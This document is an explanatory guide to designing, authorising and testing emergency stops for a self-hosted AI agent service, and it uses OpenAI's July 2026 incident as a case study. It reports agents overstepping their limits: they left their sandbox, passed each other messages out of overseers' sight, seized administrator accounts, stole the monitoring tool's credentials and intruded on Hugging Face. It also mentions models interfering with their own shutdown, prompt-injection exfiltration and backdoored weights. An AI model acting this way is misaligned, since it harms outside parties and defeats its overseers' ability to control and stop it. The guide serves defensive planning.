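# Emergency stop for a self-hosted AI service: how to design it and how to test it

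## What is an emergency stop path, and what must it reach?

An emergency stop path is the prepared set of controls, permissions and people that halts an AI service in an emergency. Refineries and chemical plants have similar automatic safety systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies this comparison to AI, and uses "kill switch" and "emergency shutdown system" for any means of quickly ending the processes behind a harmful event. American policymakers have proposed requiring such switches, and some proposals would let officials order their use.

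"Path" fits better than "switch" because an AI service usually involves more than one program or machine. A model produces text, other software turns the text into actions, and the actions affect databases, mail services and cloud accounts. Those systems keep accepting requests as long as the requests carry a valid key.

A self-hosted AI service is a model and its surrounding software, run on machines or cloud accounts that the operating organisation controls. The model is usually open-weight, which means that its developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for others to download. An organisation that uses a model through a provider's interface can ask the provider for help, since the provider runs the model and can close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot disable a copy once it has been downloaded. Any further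 copy, in a backup or on an engineer's laptop, works as well as the original. If the machines belong to a cloud company, that company could suspend the whole account, but this would also take down everything else in the account and would not affect copies elsewhere.

Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a particular switch. This role differs from that of the service owner, the named person who answers for the service and must be told when it stops. In a self-hosted service, nearly all the intervention owners work for one organisation, though often in separate teams, such as those running the machines, the firewall and the databases. This saves time because nobody has to telephone a provider. But the operator must also answer all the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues pose to anyone ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates,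 which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), a framework for handling such incidents, has a part on the responsibilities of providers and consumers, and a self-hosting company is both.

### The parts of a self-hosted service

A hypothetical company runs an open-weight model to help its staff with customers' orders. Its machines fetch the model files, which are the weights and some configuration, from a store called a registry. Each set of files has a model digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies the set and changes if even one byte changes. An inference server loads the weights into memory and answers requests. The company runs three identical copies of this program, called replicas, which share the load.

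The replicas run on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator. An orchestrator is software that records how many copies of a program should be running and starts another when one stops or disappears. This keeps the service available, but it also means that an engineer who kills a replica in an emergency may see a new one start within moments.

An inference server by itself only returns text. A model acts through an agent, which is software that lets the model choose and carry out actions using tools. In the example, the agent runs as a single agent worker. The worker sends the task to the model, carries out any tool call in the reply, sends the result back to the model and repeats the cycle. Its requests reach the replicas through a gateway, a program that checks where each request comes from and forwards it. The tools look up orders, query the customer database,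 read and write stored files, and send mail.

Real services can be more complicated than this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, describes agentic systems that also contain memory, outside data sources and planning software. Some agents can create sub-agents for part of a task. A stop path that reaches only the processes on the original design diagram would miss these sub-agents.

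The worker makes 20 tool calls a minute. If the engineer on duty needs ten minutes to find a colleague with the right permissions, the worker makes 200 more calls. Stop time therefore runs from the first harmful action until a check confirms that all the service's actions have ended, not just until someone types the stop command.

The worker in the example holds four tool credentials. A tool credential is a key, token, certificate or login session that the service uses to act on another system. The four differ in what happens to them if nobody intervenes.

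| Tool credential | What it opens | What ends it if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token | The order system | Expiry, 60 minutes after issue |
| Leased database login | The customer database | The end of the lease, when the issuing software removes the login |
| Temporary cloud session | File storage | The session's time limit |
| Permanent API key | An outside mail service | Nothing |

The remaining part is the logs that the worker, the gateway, the orchestrator and the receiving systems each write. An investigator can trust some of these more than others. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, advises readers to keep records out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's own account of events as a claim, since the receiving system writes its log independently.

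This inventory is tedious to compile, and a company has no time to do it during an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, tells operators to catalogue every role, key and service account beforehand, map the data flows, and prepare a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking production.

### Six actions

A complete stop path contains six actions. Each prevents something that the other five leave possible.

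1. Stopping the service prevents local damage, because a process with no network and no valid credentials can still delete files on the disks attached to it.
2. Removing network access, both ingress (traffic into the service) and egress (traffic out of it), prevents a process that the stop missed from sending data to an address that asks for no credential.
3. Revoking the tool credentials, which means making them stop working before they would expire, prevents someone with a copy from using them on a machine outside the company.
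4. Blocking the model from being loaded again prevents the orchestrator, a scheduled job or a colleague from starting the same files an hour or a month later.
5. Preserving evidence prevents the loss of the memory contents, temporary files and logs without which nobody can establish what the service did or what needs repair.
6. Notifying the owner prevents the staff from mistaking the halt for an ordinary outage and helpfully undoing it.

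A separate network step matters even when an agent has permission only to read, because the agent can still leak data. Heaton (2026) explains how in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. A malicious web page or document contains instructions for the agent to put private data into the next web address it visits, and the request for that address delivers the data without write permission or a stolen key.

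Deleting a file is not enough to block a load. One way to block it is admission control, a check that allows or refuses a workload before the orchestrator starts it. The check has to cover every place from which a machine could fetch a copy.

None of the six reverses anything. Mail that the agent has sent stays sent.

Not every incident calls for all six at full strength. A network block can cover one address or many connections, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, and the broader block disrupts more bystanders. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, notes that operators who cannot see how far an incident extends may suspend entire systems to be safe. An operator with good logs and a current inventory can therefore use a narrower stop.

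### Four situations that call for a stop

Sometimes an agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports a government-backed British assessment of July 2026 in which researchers found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempted attack on an open-source software project, which failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four leading AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. These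 cases come from the training and testing of very capable models, so they show that the behaviour occurs but give little indication of how often a company's order-handling agent would show it.

ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, cites a newspaper report that an agent's attempt to fix a problem at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 disrupted a cost-reporting system for 13 hours. Amazon instead blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool could have caused the same trouble. Under either explanation, the operator has to halt the agent and find out what it changed. In the example deployment, stopping the worker would halt the agent, though the operator would still have to trace its changes. The three replicas could keep answering staff who only want text, because the model files are intact and the credentials haven't been stolen.

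A stolen credential can still work after a company shuts down its own systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that thieves get hold of agents' keys when organisations leave the keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The thief then acts under a trusted identity, and the audit logs look legitimate. If someone copied the example's permanent API key, they could keep sending mail in the company's name from a machine elsewhere, even after the company switched off its whole cluster, until the mail service rejected the key.

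A service may look healthy while running a tampered model. The servers respond and every credential is where it should be, but somebody altered the weights after the company approved them and before they were loaded. The change might be a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a particular input appears. Restarting does not help, because each replica fetches the same altered files again. The operator has to compare the digest of the loaded files with the digest of the approved ones, and then keep the altered files from loading anywhere.

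An attacker who controls the server can cause all these problems at once. They may copy credentials, replace model files and leave their own program running beside the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat because it can send data out and disable defences while appearing to work normally. The operator may well need all six actions against such an attacker, and needs controls that the attacker cannot reach from the server.

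The time available is also short. Attackers now use agentic offensive frameworks, which are toolkits in which AI agents carry out the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 10,848 services running them on 8,105 hosts. Such an intrusion can go from first foothold to data theft in minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Florian Roth observes that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. An attacker controlling the example's worker at its usual pace would make 1,200 tool calls in that hour.

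### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

On 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI systems, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. The post gives interim advice to organisations that build environments in which agents act with significant autonomy. The NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance.

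Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the NCSC as telling operators that they should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt agent activity immediately. The NCSC says stopping the AI process may not be enough, so it wants controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure the model runs on.

Cutting that link keeps the worker from starting anything new, because it gets each next step from the model, but a script it has already launched will keep running. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre also advised operators to keep agent execution and inference services separate where possible. If the worker and the inference server share one container, there may be no network link between them to cut.

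Self-hosting can put the agent and the model behind the same firewall. Heaton lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction: unrestricted internet access, an approved list of destinations, access to the model's own service only, and no external access, with the model inside the sandbox (the contained environment in which the agent runs). At the strictest level, traffic between the agent and the model never crosses the company's outer firewall, so closing that firewall keeps data from leaving but doesn't cut the agent off from the model. The example deployment has a similar problem because its worker and replicas share a cluster. The company therefore needs a second barrier inside the cluster, between the worker and the gateway.

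Turner's account of the centre's advice touches on most of the six actions. The centre recommends credentials with the shortest viable lifetime, logs that nobody can alter, and named people responsible for each agent's activity. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works, but revocation is still necessary because a thief could use the example's signed token for up to an hour. Turner reports nothing about keeping a model from loading again, which is understandable in advice about agents but leaves the tampered model file uncovered.

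The promised formal guidance does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The NCSC's later posts cover other subjects. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about attacks by outsiders who use agentic frameworks, and *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) is about using agents for defence.

In the United States, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists among them shutting down undesired behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but said the practices "may also apply to deployers". For a self-hosting company, the practices have gaps. A Mitiga executive notes in TechRadar that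 the agencies' definition of an incident leaves out actions caused by a backdoored model or by instructions an attacker has planted in the agent's input. The executive also notes that their monitoring list omits identities and API tokens, where misuse of a stolen credential would show.

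## What happened when OpenAI had to stop its own agents in July 2026?

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of stopping its own agents. In July 2026, agents it was testing left their permitted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Like a self-hosting company, OpenAI controlled the models, the test and the research network. It stopped agent activity twice that month. The first stop was in early July, but the activity returned within days. The second began on 19 July, and ten days later staff found one more version of the model to shut down.

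Most of the public dates and counts come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI released on 26 August. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check key findings, and let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, work on its premises for six days. The researchers' review does not confirm the timeline of OpenAI's response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's investigation and remediation were outside the scope of their review, that OpenAI chose the dates they covered, and that it could redact non-public information. Those dates ended on 13 July, six days before the second stop began. Readers therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of its response.

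The setting was also very different from an ordinary company's. The test measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and it launched tens of thousands of agents. How long OpenAI took is therefore a poor guide to how long a small operator would need, but a small operator could easily overlook the same things OpenAI's staff did.

### The first stop

OpenAI had two chances to intervene before it did. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

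The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server from which they fetched software packages. Their activity grew until the server failed late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. Later that day OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened.

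OpenAI made this change quickly, and at first it seemed to work. The new server no longer gave new research workloads the shared credential that agents had used before, and it refused some kinds of request. Around midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

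The rebuild had wiped the old board from the running server as a side effect, according to OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some record of the messages survived, since OpenAI could later date the first one to 12 May and quote it. Two groups of staff had already seen the board, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They fixed the problems in front of them, which were a broken server and a set of abused credentials.

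The agents behind the second board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Rebuilding the server and revoking the old credentials did not change what that model had learned to try, and the agents found a route that did not need those credentials. The example company would run the same risk if it replaced the worker's four credentials, rebuilt the gateway and restarted the same model on the same tasks the next morning.

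### The second stop

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led to the second stop. It was about unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server and did not identify the test or the model, so responders had to make that connection. They began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

During the delay, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and one agent created a new administrator account. The single worker in the example deployment is far slower, but it could make 6,680 tool calls in the same time.

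The timing may have contributed to the delay, though OpenAI does not say so. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and 12:03 UTC on 19 July was just after 5 a.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six workloads that the model had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on the package server) that the agents had used for messages. The administrator account from the previous afternoon stayed active until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the test runs. Until then, any program that still had the account's login could have used it.

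The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed it from the list of available tests. At first it denied research workloads all outbound network access, and it added controls to prevent new openings to the internet. It cut those workloads off from the package server and later removed the server from that environment. Responders wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage.

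Blocking the test left other uses of the model open. OpenAI addressed the model itself over the following nine days:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the model and for its derivatives, which are models that developers make by training an existing one further.
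- On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training.

The first two entries are hard to reconcile because it is unclear what remained to stop on 25 July if every workload had ended by the 23rd. OpenAI does not explain this. Staff may not have counted the derivatives as part of the family at first, or the earlier report may have overstated how much had stopped. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The extra checkpoint turned up the next day. It carried little traffic, which may be why the first search missed it.

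OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys protecting them. An operator with one model and one registry has fewer places to search for copies, but the example company could still have a forgotten one on a test machine.

The first stop command came less than six hours after the alert, but the full stop took three weeks, counted from 8 July, when agents regained internet access, to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint. Nothing published suggests that this checkpoint did any harm, so the three weeks reflect how long OpenAI took to find everything rather than how long the damage lasted.

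### Hugging Face ended the intrusion first

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when OpenAI received its alert. The last recorded action there came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the Italian technology company noze. The cut may not fully explain why the attack ended, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July. They could not establish why.

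Hugging Face had trouble with its alerts too. Several of its monitoring systems had detected something, according to noze, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts or connected them during the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the platform had removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. It had also begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, tightened its admission controls and informed law enforcement. Serious alerts would now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

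Hugging Face used a model to investigate because the more than 17,000 recorded events were too many to read by hand. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

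Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it had no control over the model. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster. An agent may keep running after a victim blocks it, and then only its operator can stop it.

Neither company knew at first that they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it did not know which model had powered the intruder. According to the technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk that OpenAI gave in August, dates this enquiry to 16 July.

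The connection between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion emerged on 20 July. Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after tracing them to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

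The responders found the victim because they had kept those files and called the company that issued a credential to get it revoked. If they had deleted the files, the discovery might have taken longer, although the server name in Hugging Face's records could eventually have led to it.

### The response by action

Most of the steps that the two companies took fit one of the six actions in a stop path.

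| Action | OpenAI, 5–7 July | OpenAI, 19–29 July | Hugging Face, from 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Took the package server offline | Stopped the test runs; terminated six workloads; shut down the model family; ended training and inference | Removed the intruder's foothold; rebuilt machines |
| Remove network access | Restricted requests through the server | Denied outbound access; disabled 311 repositories; cut off the package server | Cut network access |
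| Revoke credentials | Revoked the agents' credentials | Removed 22 administrator accounts | Replaced affected credentials, then began a wider replacement |
| Block the model from loading again | Nothing reported | Blocked the test; locked the weights; shut down one further checkpoint | Tightened admission controls, though the model ran elsewhere |
| Preserve evidence | Kept the server's storage | Kept files from the outside account | Analysed more than 17,000 recorded events |
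| Notify | Told the server software's developer of the flaw; leaders remained unaware of the message board | Reported regularly to executives; told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Told the public on 16 July; told law enforcement |

The 311 repositories are listed under network access because agents used them to pass messages to each other. Those messages stayed inside OpenAI's research environment, where an outer firewall could not block them. If the example company added a second agent worker, the two workers could pass messages in the same way through a shared folder or database table.

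### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that it had missed early signals, and much of its plan covers staff responsibilities. It promises to set triggers that require staff to escalate a concern, list more clearly which teams must respond, and specify who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Its monitoring now pages staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, and they have 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false.

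OpenAI is also building a tool that would halt tests across the whole company by workload, type of agent or task. Responders would no longer have to hunt for each run, which suggests that they had no such tool in July. The report lists the tool under "Changes made" but describes it as still in development. OpenAI is also working on ending a run automatically when the person on call does not answer.

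OpenAI now wants two independent network barriers around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It also wants controls that prevent a workload from changing its own boundaries. The report advises companies to assume that capable agents may attack the security controls themselves. This risk was real after 19 July, because the stolen secrets included the monitoring tool's credentials.

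OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on past events, after it had improved its monitoring for these behaviours with hindsight. A different incident might be harder to catch.

The effectiveness of such measures is disputed. On 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, operators will still need a working emergency stop even with better security controls.

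After the first stop, in early July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after taking the server offline. After the second stop, it kept ExploitGym disabled, required separate clearance for lower-risk cyber tests, and made each workload's return depend on restrictions, monitoring and review. By 26 August, some research workloads were slowly resuming, while others still needed upgrades before they could run.

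## Who may trigger the stop, who must be told, and where should the controls sit?

An emergency control that runs inside the AI service can fail with it. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. If OpenAI had kept its stop command as a script on that cluster, the agents could have altered or deleted it. A company therefore has to decide where the controls sit before it decides who may use them.

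### Controls outside the service

The controls must work when an attacker or an agent has taken over part of the service, when the service is overloaded and when it is down. A stop button inside the example cluster would be unreliable in all these conditions. An attacker who controlled the cluster could lock the engineers out. During an overload, a command sent through the gateway could get stuck behind other requests. And if the company's single sign-on system (one login that opens many systems) ran on the same cluster, an outage would prevent engineers from logging in to the mail service's website to cancel the permanent API key.

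In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation or on anything the model can change. A prompt instruction to accept a stop is therefore not a control. Perez adds that the program around the model is ordinary software, so engineers can revoke its credentials or cut its connections whatever the model writes. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the switch as a separate control plane, meaning a set of management tools outside the agent's own software.

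The example company could set up a small stop machine outside the cluster. The machine has its own account on each system it controls: Kubernetes, the firewall, the order system, the customer database, the cloud provider and the mail service. It reaches them over a management network that carries no traffic from the AI service, with a mobile connection as a backup. Engineers log in with physical security keys, so they need neither single sign-on nor an emailed code, which may never arrive if the company's mail passes through the service they are trying to cut off. A printed copy of the commands helps if the stop machine breaks.

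The stop machine cannot be completely independent of the cluster, but the company can avoid the worst overlaps. If the two shared a cloud account, for example, anyone who took over that account would control both.

Attackers may also target the stop controls. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The stop machine should therefore run nothing else and accept no logins from the cluster.

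The company also has to decide what happens if the stop machine loses contact with the service. Process plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe state when they lose power or a signal. The gateway could likewise refuse the worker's requests until contact returns. But a broken cable would then halt a healthy service, so a company might reasonably choose an alarm instead if its agent can do little harm.

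### How much to stop

A company that has only a broad control must use it even when a narrow one would be enough. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The example company can prepare several stops that range from narrow to broad.

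| What stops | What keeps working | When it fits | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The worker's other tasks | One task has gone wrong and the worker still obeys commands | The member of staff who started it |
| One tool, such as mail | Order look-ups, database queries, file storage | All the harm comes through that tool | Any on-call engineer |
| The agent worker | Text answers from the three replicas | The agent misbehaves and nobody knows why | Any on-call engineer |
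| The whole AI service | The company's other systems; staff handle orders by hand | Someone may have altered the model or entered the service | Any on-call engineer |
| Shared systems, such as the cluster or the customer database | Only what does not depend on them | An attacker may be using them | The head of operations, or the on-call engineer if nobody answers within five minutes |

The worker itself has to carry out the cancellation of a single task, so the company can't rely on this option if the worker is compromised. The company can enforce the larger stops from outside the worker, at the mail service, the orchestrator or the firewall.

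Stopping only the system at fault disrupts less work than shutting everything down. In the opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026), an executive at the software vendor ThoughtSpot, argues that a total shutdown does more damage than the incident and that companies should revoke only the faulty system's access. SC Media's commentary *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* objects that a kill switch comes too late, because the model has already acted by the time anyone uses it. On this view, the underlying failure is that the agent had more access than anyone intended.

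Both commentaries make a good case against relying on a single switch. But revoking one agent's access is also an emergency stop, and someone still has to prepare it and have the authority to use it. Better access rules would reduce the number of incidents, though some would still happen and need to be stopped.

People also hesitate less over a narrow stop. An engineer who can switch off mail and leave order look-ups running has less reason to wake a manager than one who can only halt everything. A fallback also reduces hesitation, because a stop causes little disruption if the example company's staff can process orders by hand for an afternoon. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the chief executive of Keeper Security, a security company, urges organisations to plan how they would keep working if a model became unavailable.

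A narrow stop is possible only if the company can tell its agents and programs apart. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, an executive at the security company DigiCert recommends dividing agents into small groups and giving each workload its own identity, so that the operator can revoke one identity without revoking the others. The worker in the example already has a separate credential for each tool, but if the company's billing program used the same mail key, cancelling that key would also stop the invoices.

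A broad stop requires less diagnosis than a narrow one. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator might block a malicious user by network address, but an agent that has escaped its environment unnoticed may call for several broad measures at once. A narrow stop can also leave the agent able to do harm in other ways. Perez notes that an agent cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another tool or find a different channel. If the worker in the example lost access to mail, it might put the same text into an order record that customers can read. OpenAI's first stop had a similar weakness because it left the model in use.

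How an operator weighs a needless stop against a missed one should depend on what the agent can damage. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for supervising agents, with four levels of containment meant to keep useful work going. When the system's record of an agent's actions arrives late or out of order, the part that checks sequences of actions may miss a violation but should never halt legitimate work by mistake. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the bank Barclays, prefer this because they think a mistaken halt is often the worse error. For the worker in the example, a missed stop is more likely to be worse, because ten more minutes of misdirected mail could expose 200 customers' details, while a needless halt creates some manual work.

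A workable rule is to use the narrowest stop that the evidence already supports, without spending time looking for a narrower one. If the engineer can see that only mail is affected, switching off mail is enough. If the cause is unclear, the engineer stops the worker and investigates afterwards. If there are signs of theft or tampering, the engineer stops the whole service.

### Who may stop and who may restart

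IT Brew points out that when a company buys software with AI built in, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer has the authority to trigger the stop. A self-hosting company has no vendor to wait for, but its staff may still wait for one another, or advise against a stop, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

People who are allowed to press a stop button do not always press it. Perez describes how, in February 2026, a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.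 One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but reminding people takes little effort.

Trained professionals hesitate too. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to Perez they do so in only about 3% of cases.

California's refinery rules offer a model for dividing authority. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A refinery needs a qualified person to make that decision because an abrupt stop can cause a gas release or a runaway reaction. Stopping the worker in the example leaves at most some half-finished orders, so the on-call engineer can stop the AI service without asking anyone. Any employee who notices strange mail can phone the engineer and ask for a stop. A service that controls machinery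 or supports patients would need caution closer to the refinery's.

The company should also put in writing that nobody will be disciplined for stopping the service in good faith. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without controlling it. An engineer who expects to be blamed in this way will look for a manager before stopping the service.

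To stop the service, the engineer uses an emergency account that exists only for this purpose. It can disable, disconnect and revoke, but it cannot read customer data, delete logs or start anything. Someone who stole the account could cause an outage but could not use it to steal data or hide the evidence. Some systems make this separation difficult. In Kubernetes, permission to set the number of replicas to zero normally also allows raising it again, so the company would need a small program on the stop machine that can only set it to zero.

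The company keeps the physical keys for these accounts in two places and checks regularly that they work. In a Kiteworks survey cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked for organisations with no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products and has an interest in such findings, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

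A stop control can also be misused. The Indian Express (2026) reports a concern that hackers could exploit a kill switch to get into an AI system. An agent may obey the wrong person. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop commands should therefore go to the stop machine, which checks who sent them, and never through the agent's chat window.

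It is better to let one engineer stop the service at once than to require a second person's approval, which would prevent some misuse but could delay the stop if that person is asleep. Every login to an emergency account should alert the owner and the security team, and the log should record who used which key. If the whole team shared a password, the log would not show who acted.

A restart is rarely as urgent as a stop, so it can wait until two people approve it. In the example, these are the service owner and a security lead who did not help build the service. They need written evidence that the responders know the cause, have traced the agent's changes, replaced the affected credentials and checked the model digest. Without such a rule, people who want to get back to work may restart the service too soon. After its first stop, OpenAI resumed testing before its leaders knew about the message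 board.

A staged restart limits the damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Anthropic restored access to its two withdrawn models in steps, after training a filter that blocked the bypass the government had objected to. The example company could bring back the replicas first, then the worker with permission only to look things up, and mail last.

### Whom to tell, and how

Notification begins as soon as the stop command has gone out. The responder should never delay the command in order to write a message. The people to tell are:

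- the service owner and a deputy, who take over the decisions about repair and restart;
- the staff who use the service, who have to switch to manual work and might otherwise try to revive it;
- the operators of the order system, the customer database, the file storage and the mail service, which may still hold instructions from the worker.

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* illustrates the last point with an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. In the mail example, only the mail service, an outside company, can tell whether messages are waiting in its queue, so the responder needs its emergency contact and the account number on paper.

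The message must go over a channel that still works after the stop and that the attacker cannot read. This rules out the mail service that the responder is cutting off, a chat system on the same cluster, and anything that requires single sign-on. Phone calls and text messages from an outside paging service work if the paging service has its own logins and list of numbers. The list should also exist on paper, since the company's file storage may be unreachable.

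The first message should explain what has stopped, what is still running, what nobody knows yet, what each group must do and when the next message will come. For the example, after the agent has begun writing to customers unprompted, it could read:

> Tuesday 8 December, 14:40. We deliberately stopped the order assistant's agent at 14:32 because it was sending customers mail that none of our staff had asked for. Do not restart the agent. The agent worker is off, but the model still answers text questions. We do not yet know how many customers received mail, or whether more is waiting at the mail service. Sales staff: please handle orders by hand. Order system, database and storage teams: please hold any unfinished changes from the agent's accounts and keep all logs. Service owner: please call within five minutes. The on-call engineer is leading the response. Call the emergency number printed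 on your staff card. We will send the next message at 15:10, even if we have no news.

The words "on purpose" are there to keep anyone from restarting the service in an attempt to help. The message gives no cause because a wrong guess in the first ten minutes can send everyone looking in the wrong place. It refers to a number staff already have so they can check that the message is genuine.

If the owner does not answer within five minutes, the paging service calls the deputy, and after another five minutes without an answer, it calls the head of operations. The stop stays in place throughout, and a lack of response does not count as permission to restart. The on-call engineer may still widen the stop in the meantime. A small operator can fit these escalation steps on one page. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers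 define such steps in advance and rehearse them regularly.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant here, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, to build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A company that builds a high-risk system around an open-weight model for its own use would probably have both sets of duties.

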